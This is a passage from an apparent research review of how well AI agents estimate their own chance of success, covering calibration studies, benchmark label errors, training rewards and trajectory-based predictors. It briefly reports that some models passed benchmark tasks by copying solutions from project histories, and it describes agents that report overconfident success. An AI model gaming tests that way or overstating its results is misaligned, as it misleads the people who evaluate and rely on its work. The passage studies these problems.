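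Before the work, this second agent saw only the task and the project. During the work, it saw the first agent's trajectory up to the quarter, half and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it saw the project with the finished patch (the set of code changes) already applied. It never did the work itself, so the study measures whether a model can judge what a copy of itself will do or has done. In Barkan's experiment, by contrast, the agent judged its own work in the same conversation.

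The table gives the average estimate in each setting, followed by the AUROC and its 95% interval where Kaddour and colleagues report one. The last column shows the results when the agent was prompted to look for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%; 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 73%; 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
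| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%; 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 47%; 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The agents were clearly overconfident: their estimates after the work exceeded their actual success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. The evidence that they can tell their successes from their failures is much weaker. Of the seven intervals, only the one for Claude's search for bugs was entirely above 0.5, the level expected by chance. Gemini's estimates before the work could hardly have separated successes from failures, because almost all of them were close to 100%.

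All three models' predictions had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, even though the models had less information beforehand. None of the differences is significant alone, and 100 tasks with as few as 22 successes are too few to detect such small differences reliably. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from what made the task hard. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the browser qutebrowser. Beforehand, the second agent gave a 45% chance of success, noting that the solution needed the exact name of a Chromium setting, which it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

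Asking several models does little to correct this optimism if they all share it. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, using 50% as the cutoff. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Favouritism towards their own work explains little of the models' confidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT did succeed more often on the full set of tasks. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches.

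### Doubt that did not track failure

The agents became less confident as they worked. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, GPT's average estimate of its chance of success was 67%, 63% and 47%, Gemini's was 87%, 80% and 67%, and Claude's was 58%, 37% and 17%. Claude's estimate at three quarters was 10 points below its real success rate. When Claude was shown the finished patches, its average estimate rose back to 61%.

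The estimates did not fall mainly on the tasks that were going wrong, so a drop gave the harness little basis for stopping the agent or calling a person. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. GPT's AUROC remained near 0.53 and Claude's dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, while Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues call Claude a partial exception because the size of its fall was weakly related to the outcome, but its estimate fell more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A rule that stopped the work after a large drop would therefore have stopped slightly more of the good attempts than of the bad ones.

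The fall also conflicts with the rise that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they elicited confidence differently. Barkan's agent was in the middle of its own work, while Kaddour's second agent reviewed an unfinished trajectory and was prompted to consider whether there were signs of confusion, which invites doubt about any unfinished work. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown. In both, average confidence changed a lot for reasons that had little to do with the outcome.

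### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues compared two prompts for assessing a finished patch. The ordinary prompt asks the agent to review the patch and estimate the probability that it is correct. The adversarial prompt first tells the agent to find edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail, then asks for the probability.

One task was to make the book catalogue OpenLibrary return a missing identifier in its search results. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success because it matched how the program handled similar identifiers. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function built the response without that field. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

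Average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points, and the share of failed patches given an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. ECE improved for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A review took 23.4 steps instead of 12.7 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

Calibration could improve because the agent found real bugs, or equally because the prompt lowered all its estimates, which helps whenever most patches fail. On tasks where GPT succeeded 85% of the time but gave an average estimate of 73%, lowering that average by 12 points would make its calibration worse.

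Comparing how far the estimates fell on good and bad patches helps separate these explanations, because an agent that finds real bugs should lose more confidence in bad patches. GPT-5.2-Codex lost 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, and its AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55, so the prompt lowered its estimates without helping it tell good patches from bad. Gemini lost 5 points on passing patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude lost 8 and 16. These differences suggest that both agents found real bugs, but either difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.18$ for Gemini and $p = 0.09$ for Claude).

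If a prompt only lowers GPT's estimates, a curve fitted to past results can do the same without a longer review. Fitting such a curve to GPT's ordinary estimates, a method called Platt scaling, reduced their ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial review. The 0.01 makes the method look better than it is, because Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing the fitted curve on separate tasks, and giving every one of these 100 tasks a 35% chance of success would produce an ECE of zero. The result still supports their point that GPT's longer review added nothing that past results couldn't provide.

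Combining the estimates made before and after the work did not solve the problem either. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's ECE to 0.32. Taking the higher gave the best AUROCs in the study for GPT and Claude, 0.68 and 0.65, but also the worst overconfidence.

### How much of the gap comes from faulty tests

All these figures assume the benchmark's tests are correct. If a test rejects a correct patch, an agent that was rightly confident looks overconfident. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decision, flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and software engineers who reviewed the same candidates flagged 34.1%.

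Suppose that a share $b$ of the tasks is broken, that each of those rejects all correct work, and that the agent is equally able on broken and sound tasks. If its true success rate is $s$, the benchmark records only $r = (1-b)s$, so

$$s = \frac{r}{1-b}.$$

With $b = 0.3$, GPT's 35% becomes 50%. It stated 73%, so a gap of 23 points remains.

| Model | Stated after the work | Recorded success | Adjusted success | Remaining gap |
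|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 50% | 23 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 31% | 46 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 39% | 22 points |

On these assumptions, the gap would disappear only if 52% of the tasks were broken for GPT, 56% for Claude and 71% for Gemini.

The calculation also assumes that the 100 sampled tasks contain the same share of faulty tasks as the public set. If that share were 34.1%, the engineers' figure, GPT's gap would be 20 points. The assumption that agents do equally well on broken and sound tasks is harder to defend, because some of the broken tasks have vague or misleading descriptions that make the work harder. If agents do worse on those, the true gap is larger. But an agent might instead have done correct work on every broken task and received no credit for any of it. True success would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57%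 for Claude. All three would still be overconfident, though Claude by only 4 points.

Other faults instead let incomplete work pass. OpenAI lists tests that barely check the requested feature, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% in the pipeline's count. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help, found many such cases. In one, users should have been able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The audit also found a task whose tests demanded a wrong answer, because the original developers had written the "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of" and corrected it only later.

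Lenient tests make agents look less overconfident than they are. If, on the engineers' figures, every submission passes on the 9.4% of tasks with lenient tests and fails on the other broken tasks, GPT's true success rate would be $(0.35-0.094)/0.659$, or 39%, and its overconfidence gap would be 34 points.

There is another reason to think 50% is too high. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from passing 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks rejected all correct solutions, no model could pass more than 70%. Newer models must therefore pass some broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or knowledge of the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that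 some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. If GPT-5.2-Codex passed even a few broken tasks, its adjusted success rate was below 50%.

Bad labels also pull AUROC towards 0.5, though here the effect is small. On the assumptions behind the 50% figure, 15 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really correct patches. If its confidence was no different on broken tasks, comparing those 15 with recorded successes gives 0.5 on average, and the recorded AUROC is

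$$\tfrac{50}{65}A + \tfrac{15}{65}\times 0.5,$$

where $A$ is the true value. A recorded 0.58 then corresponds to 0.60, and 0.62 to 0.66. Faulty tests cannot be hiding good discrimination unless they fail in some more systematic way.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how faulty tasks affect calibration on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. Rabanser's team scored the same agents on all 50 tasks and on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was higher on the sound tasks, and calibration was better for nearly every agent. Faulty labels had therefore inflated the measured overconfidence, but the agents were still severely overconfident on the sound tasks, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models.

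### Whether more capable agents predict better

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from the share of tasks an agent solves. They divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety (how much harm failures do). To measure predictability, they have the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, with the full conversation still in its context. They then calculate one minus the ECE, the AUROC, and one minus the Brier score, each with 1 as the best score. The last is the overall predictability score.

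The tests covered 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), with five runs of each task. The tasks came from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculation. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Discrimination improved less. On τ-bench it generally rose, but from a low level. For most models, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside random ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, discrimination stayed about the same overall and fell in some of the newest models. The researchers suggest that agents get more clues on τ-bench, where their actions are limited and the simulated customer reacts to what they do, while trouble on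 the open web is harder to foresee.

They also suggest that training has made models less overconfident, but part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always states 85% confidence is overconfident by 35 points when it solves half its tasks and perfectly calibrated when it solves 85% of them, even though its predictions haven't changed. Its Brier score improves from 0.37 to 0.13, so the overall predictability score also rises with accuracy. Its AUROC would stay the same, and AUROC is the measure that improved least.

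For the same reason, the older results only partly carry over to current models. Frontier models now pass about 80% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, so a model that still estimated a 77% chance of success there would no longer count as overconfident. It would still be overconfident on harder work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests nine current models on 69 coding tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code. Claude Fable 5.1 completed every step in only 17.8% of its runs, so an estimate of 77% would be 59 points too high.

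### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent can have a good AUROC because it recognises hard tasks, even if it doesn't notice when an attempt at an ordinary task is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures these abilities separately by running the same tasks repeatedly. The agents used Qwen2.5, a family of small open models from 2024, on household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. Before any special training, confidence in the first few steps had an AUROC of about 0.83 across different tasks. For distinguishing successful from failed runs of the same task, the two reported AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.46.

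Over whole runs, confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.65. The number of steps taken so far separated them better, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.68, because successful and failed runs differ in length. Counting steps requires no self-evaluation, so an agent's confidence during a run should predict success better than the step count does before anyone relies on it.

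Newer agents also succeed on a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *Multi-step SWE*, Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts but succeeded in 10.1% of all attempts. On the tasks it solved at least once, it therefore succeeded about 37% of the time. For such a task, 37% is roughly the best estimate anyone could give before an attempt begins, so a user who wants to know whether a particular attempt worked needs evidence from that attempt.

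## What makes agents' confidence more accurate

Fitting a curve to past results corrects an agent's average overconfidence but leaves it no better at telling successes from failures. Prompting the agent to look for bugs gave at best weak signs of improvement. To tell successes from failures better, an agent needs information that the original confidence values lack, and researchers have looked for it in training and in the agent's trajectory. Some of the overconfidence may come from how benchmarks grade models.

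### Grading that rewards "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine, including SWE-bench, grade this way.

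A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\lambda,$$

which is positive only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For answering to pay only above a confidence threshold $t$, the penalty must be

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

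GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of 100 tasks in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. If it submitted every patch, it would score 35 under ordinary grading, $35-65=-30$ with the 50% threshold, and $35-3\times65=-160$ with the 75% threshold. An agent that gave every task a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated, but it would abstain on every task at either threshold and score zero. To score well, an agent must be able to tell its good patches from its bad ones.

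Kalai and colleagues want benchmark instructions to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses freely ranks higher when the penalty is small, and a cautious model ranks higher when it is large, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of penalty. If the penalty is stated, a model can adjust to it, and the same model can be best at every threshold. They also want mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule, because a separate test for invented answers would leave the other benchmarks rewarding guesses. The rule rewards accurate confidence, but models still need a way to develop it.

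### What training does to confidence

The same incentive can operate in training, where the grade becomes the reward. Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right 70% of the time. When asked whether an answer is correct, the model gives "Yes" the probability $q$. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example text, and penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token. If "Yes" is the right reply in 70% of the examples, the average penalty is

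$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.7$. Reinforcement learning with one point for each right verdict gives an average reward of

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The model therefore gains by moving towards certainty.

Xie and colleagues made a more general version of this argument and tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same 35,000 examples, which covered seven question-answering and classification tests and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right. They trained the first copy with supervised fine-tuning and the second with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For the third, they used direct preference optimization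 (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination. The change is clearest on trivia questions when sorted into ten equal groups by confidence. In the fifth group, the original model's average confidence was 100%, but only 45% of its answers were right. After supervised fine-tuning, the fifth group had 46% confidence and 44% accuracy. After GRPO, it had 1% confidence and 44% accuracy, so the model was almost certain its answers were wrong when nearly half were right. Changing the threshold for looking up information made little difference to the original model, but raising it from 10% to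 90% increased the share of questions the fine-tuned model looked up from 1.6% to 83.5%.

The study's summary says GRPO and DPO degrade confidence, yet expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy rather than better confidence. Their experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair an overconfident model and that more reinforcement learning largely fails to. It cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence, because every copy of the model had already undergone reinforcement learning. OpenAI's plots of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are more direct evidence. They show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

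The source of the training examples also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy there fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used correct solutions the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. All seven tests use short questions, so it is unknown whether the method works as well on long agent tasks.

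### Putting confidence into the reward

Reinforcement learning can also improve confidence if the reward depends on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the squared error from the usual reward. With $y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

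$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being correct, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but receive no reward.

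Other proper scoring rules can fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence scores $0.5+\ln 0.5=-0.19$ on average, so the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to expose the model to different degrees of uncertainty. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Adding confidence to the reward improved both calibration (an ECE of 0.03) and discrimination (an AUROC of 0.69), while accuracy fell only slightly, to 62.1%.

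Discrimination carried over to six other sets of questions far better than calibration did. The AUROC stayed at 0.68 on average, but the ECE was 0.21, which is still much better than the ordinary model's 0.46.

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar reward to a medical agent. High confidence brings the agent a large reward when its answer is right and a large penalty when it is wrong. Training needs only a record of which answers were correct, not examples of the right confidence to state.

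### Training an agent to foresee failure

An agent's action can be sensible even when the task is going to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore trains confidence on the final outcome. With every action in the household simulation ALFWorld, a Qwen2.5-7B agent stated its chance of completing the task. During training, the agent attempted each task six times, and every step was labelled with the outcome of its run, $Y=1$ for success or 0 for failure. The agent received a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$ for a step with confidence $c$, and a separate reward for completing the task.

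Four variants of this reward reduced ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction came from learning the base rate, as average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs. (About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs were longer, so they contributed more steps.) Discrimination also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps of each run rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

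Training mainly helped the agent recognise hard tasks sooner. On 64 tasks, the untrained agent always gave its first-step confidence as exactly 50%. After training, first-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But the agent became no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. In a second environment, the text game TextWorld, this ability improved by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. So far, this training would therefore be of little help to a user who wants to know whether a particular attempt is going wrong.

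Training on recorded runs produced larger gains, raising AUROC on the simulated shopping site WebShop from 0.46 to 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.80 there, and it beat the trained confidence on ALFWorld (0.79 against 0.68) and TextWorld (0.86 against 0.72). Training did add something beyond these two clues, since with their effects removed, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63 on ALFWorld, 0.68 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop, while the untrained confidence was close to chance on all three.

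### Reading the whole trajectory

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) trains a small separate model to predict whether an agent's run succeeded, without changing the agent itself. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, 2026) designed it because an agent's final answer can look certain even when an early step went wrong. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong person may report that person's birthday with complete confidence.

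HTC first records the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, at every step. It then reduces this record to 48 statistics, or features, which describe:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- how confident the model was in the first and last steps
- how long the run was, in steps and tokens

The calibrator combines these features $x$ into a probability of success:

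$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

HTC learns the weights $w$ and the shift $b$ from past runs with known outcomes. The formula is Platt scaling with 48 input features instead of one. Because a run can score high on one feature and low on another, HTC can change the order of the runs and so improve discrimination, which ordinary Platt scaling cannot do.

Runs are expensive, so the researchers had at most 500 for each benchmark. To keep the calibrator from fitting noise in so little data, they penalized large weights. One version keeps all 48 features, while the *reduced* version uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They tested each calibrator on runs that were not used to train it.

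The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence and with the token probabilities of its last step, rescaled to fit past results. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions written by experts.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Last step, rescaled | HTC, reduced |
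|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121; 0.655 | 0.071; 0.698 | 0.068; 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454; 0.593 | 0.139; 0.610 | 0.102; 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656; 0.614 | 0.436; 0.628 | 0.031; 0.644 |

HTC clearly improved discrimination on SimpleQA and GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, it greatly improved calibration but barely improved discrimination. The rescaling in the middle column lacks the shift $b$, so it cannot produce the low values that suit an exam that agents mostly fail. Platt scaling of the stated confidence includes the shift and would probably have closed much of the gap in ECE.

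A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked on HotpotQA about as well as one trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, it did much worse than one trained on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.304 instead of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.629 instead of 0.706. Another calibrator, trained on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its probabilities were far off, with an ECE of 0.504 instead of 0.031. If the main cause of this error was the lower success rate on the harder exam, a user could correct most of it by checking some results and adjusting $b$.

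The researchers also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and applied it to the tool-use questions of GAIA. It had a lower ECE than a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142). The GAIA-trained calibrator had the better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and Brier score (0.233 against 0.245), so it would be the better choice for deciding which runs to review. However, with only 165 tasks, these differences may be due to chance. Both calibrators require a model that returns token probabilities.

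### Carrying doubt forward

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (AUQ; Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) needs only the agent's stated confidence and uses it while the agent is still working. Ordinary agents record their actions and observations but not their uncertainty, so a guess at step 2 can look like an established fact by step 10. With AUQ, the agent writes a confidence value and a short explanation with each action, and both stay in its context for later steps.

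If the model's confidence in an action falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the harness withholds the action and prompts three times for a response to the doubt the model just described. The harness then scores each proposed action by adding the confidence of the samples that chose it and dividing by three. If two samples choose to open the fridge, with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and one chooses the cupboard with 0.95, the fridge wins by 0.53 to 0.32. If the winning score is still below the threshold, an agent that normally sees only its last few steps gets the full history. With a threshold of 0.8, any disagreement among the samples triggers this, because two samples can contribute at most 0.67.

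To judge a whole run, one has to combine the confidence of its steps into a single score. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues compare the last value, the mean and the lowest. Suppose two runs have three steps each:

| Run | Confidence at each step | Last | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 40%, 95% | 95% | 75% | 40% |
| B | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If A's doubtful second step was a mistake that ruined the task and B succeeded, the mean and the lowest value rank the runs correctly, but the last value does not. If A recovered from the mistake and B failed, only the last value ranks them correctly. The lowest value also tends to fall as runs get longer, because each extra step is another chance for a low number, so it partly measures length.

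The results on ALFWorld show what each part of AUQ contributes. The ordinary agent here is ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting.

| Agent | Success | ECE, last | ECE, lowest | AUROC, last | AUROC, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.255 | 0.913 | 0.667 |
| With remembered doubts | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.963 | 0.807 |
| With reflection | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.131 | 0.958 | 0.774 |
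| With both | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.093 | 0.968 | 0.791 |

Remembering doubts improved both calibration and discrimination but barely changed the success rate, so a higher success rate cannot explain the better calibration. It may explain much of the calibration improvement from the full method, which raised the success rate by 10.7 points and lowered last-step ECE by 0.13. On WebShop, the full method raised the success rate from 29.3% to 42.9% but last-step AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.888.

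The lowest value was better calibrated than the last, but the last value separated successful runs from failed ones much better. Part of this advantage is probably hindsight. A successful run ends when the agent completes the task, while a failed run can continue to the limit of 50 steps, and by then the agent has plenty of evidence that it is stuck. The last value therefore helps a user sort finished runs, but a harness cannot use it to stop a bad run early.

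Reflection also made the agent more confident in some bad plans. Confidence often rose more on tasks the agent failed than on tasks it completed, partly because confidence in successful runs started high and had less room to rise. The paper reports that AUQ corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes, but these figures must be shares of all tasks, because the difference between them is exactly the 10.7-point rise in the success rate. On that reading, AUQ corrected about 39% of the failures and spoiled about 6% of the successes.

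### Moving to a new agent

Models change every few months, so a predictor trained on the runs of older agents must also work on new ones. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested this with 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. The predictor uses an agent's actions and tool responses, and ends the run as soon as its confidence in success or failure reaches 95%. It does not use the agent's stated confidence. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents at a time and applied it to the tenth.

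It ended 2,822 runs early. Its predictions of success had an average confidence of 96.6% and were right 94.6% of the time. For predictions of failure, the figures were 96.1% and 85.4%.

These averages hide a large error for one agent. The predictor forecast success for GPT-5-mini in 235 runs, with an average confidence of 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. A gap of about 14 points remained even after Cao corrected for GPT-5-mini's own base rate, using outcomes that a user would not have in advance. Predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail were about 11 points too confident, though there were only 41 of them. Both errors persisted when Cao varied the agents used for training, the tasks and the threshold.

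Most agents did not show errors this large. When the same predictor was applied to two new agents, its calibration error typically differed between them by about 2 points for success and 4 for failure, both below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as a sign of a general problem. Neither of the two large errors clearly recurred on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, where the predictor's confidence never rose high enough to count as a prediction of success for GPT-5-mini. The large errors may depend on the benchmark as well as the agent.

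The audit measures calibration, not discrimination, but a rule that acts at 95% confidence depends on calibration. A user could have found the GPT-5-mini error by checking 50 runs that the predictor declared successful. One or two would fail if its 97% estimate were accurate, but at the real rate about eleven would.

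## Signals of error inside the model, and the AutoMeco test

An agent's early mistake can waste every step after it, so a harness would ideally catch mistakes as they happen. The trajectory calibrator in the previous section used token probabilities to judge only finished runs. AutoMeco, a benchmark that Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, tests whether signals inside a model can identify individual wrong steps. The signals did so only weakly, and they did worse on hard problems than on easy ones. Later studies trained classifiers on the model's internal state and recovered much more information than the model's stated confidence conveys. However, some of that information seems to reflect the model's own assessment of its answer, which can be wrong.

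### How AutoMeco works

The model solves a mathematics problem in steps labelled "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, so that software can split the solution. For each step, the software records the model's token probabilities and its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. A formula combines these records into one score, the internal signal. A separate *process reward model*, trained to judge individual reasoning steps, rates the step's correctness from 0 to 1, and a threshold converts the rating into a label of correct or incorrect. AutoMeco then measures how well the internal signal separates correct steps from incorrect ones.

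In one example, John drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 mph and turns round. He sits in traffic for 2 hours, then drives for half an hour at 30 mph and an hour and a half at 80 mph. He has covered 135 of the 180 miles back, so he is 45 miles from home. The model worked out each distance correctly and added them up to 315 miles, but in its seventh and last step it put John 315 miles from home, as if he had never turned round. The reward model rated the first six steps 0.99 and the last 0.34, so only the last counts as incorrect. A good signal would be lower on that step than on the other six.

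AutoMeco ranks signal formulas by how well they identify a given model's own wrong steps. A high score does not mean that the model makes fewer mistakes or can report them. The model solves each problem in a single reply, without tools, and Ma and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work. An agent's step may be a sensible command that fails because a file is missing, and training on mathematics gives a reward model no basis for labelling such a step.

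### Six signals

Four of the signals use token probabilities. Suppose a step has $T$ tokens, and let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. *Maximum probability* is the average probability of the likeliest token:

$$\text{Maxprob} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max_v p_t(v)$$

*Perplexity*, as the paper defines it, averages the negative logarithm of the same probability, so one very uncertain token counts for more:

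$$\text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln \max_v p_t(v)$$

(Perplexity usually means the exponential of such an average, which would put the steps in the same order.)

*Entropy* depends on all the possible tokens, not only the likeliest:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

If the most likely token has a probability of 50% and one other token has the remaining 50%, the entropy at that position is 0.69. If fifty other tokens have 1% each instead, the entropy is 2.65, although the maximum probability is still 50%. The fourth signal, *change in entropy*, is a step's entropy minus the previous step's, on the theory that a sudden rise in uncertainty accompanies a mistake.

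The other two signals use hidden states. They average the hidden states over the step's tokens at each layer, which gives a path through the network's $L$ layers. Let $M_\ell$ be the distance that the path covers between one layer and the next, and $A_\ell$ the angle through which it turns. *CoE-R* (CoE stands for chain-of-embedding) compares these with the direct distance and angle between the two ends of the path:

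$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell\left(\frac{M_\ell}{M_{\text{ends}}}-\frac{A_\ell}{A_{\text{ends}}}\right)$$

*CoE-C* treats each change as an arrow with length $M_\ell$ and direction $A_\ell$, adds the arrows, and divides the length of the result by $L$:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_\ell M_\ell\, e^{iA_\ell}\right|$$

High perplexity and entropy indicate doubt, so Ma and colleagues use their reciprocals, and they reverse the sign of the change in entropy. A higher score on any of the six signals should then mean that a step is more likely to be correct.

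### Two more metrics

Besides AUROC, the chance that a random correct step outscores a random incorrect one, AutoMeco reports FPR95 and AUPR.

*FPR95*, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of incorrect steps that a threshold accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct ones. Guessing gives 95%, and lower is better. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, entropy scored 92.6%. The FPR95 values for this model and dataset are all multiples of 1/54, which implies that 54 of the 1,266 steps were labeled incorrect and that entropy's threshold accepted 50 of them.

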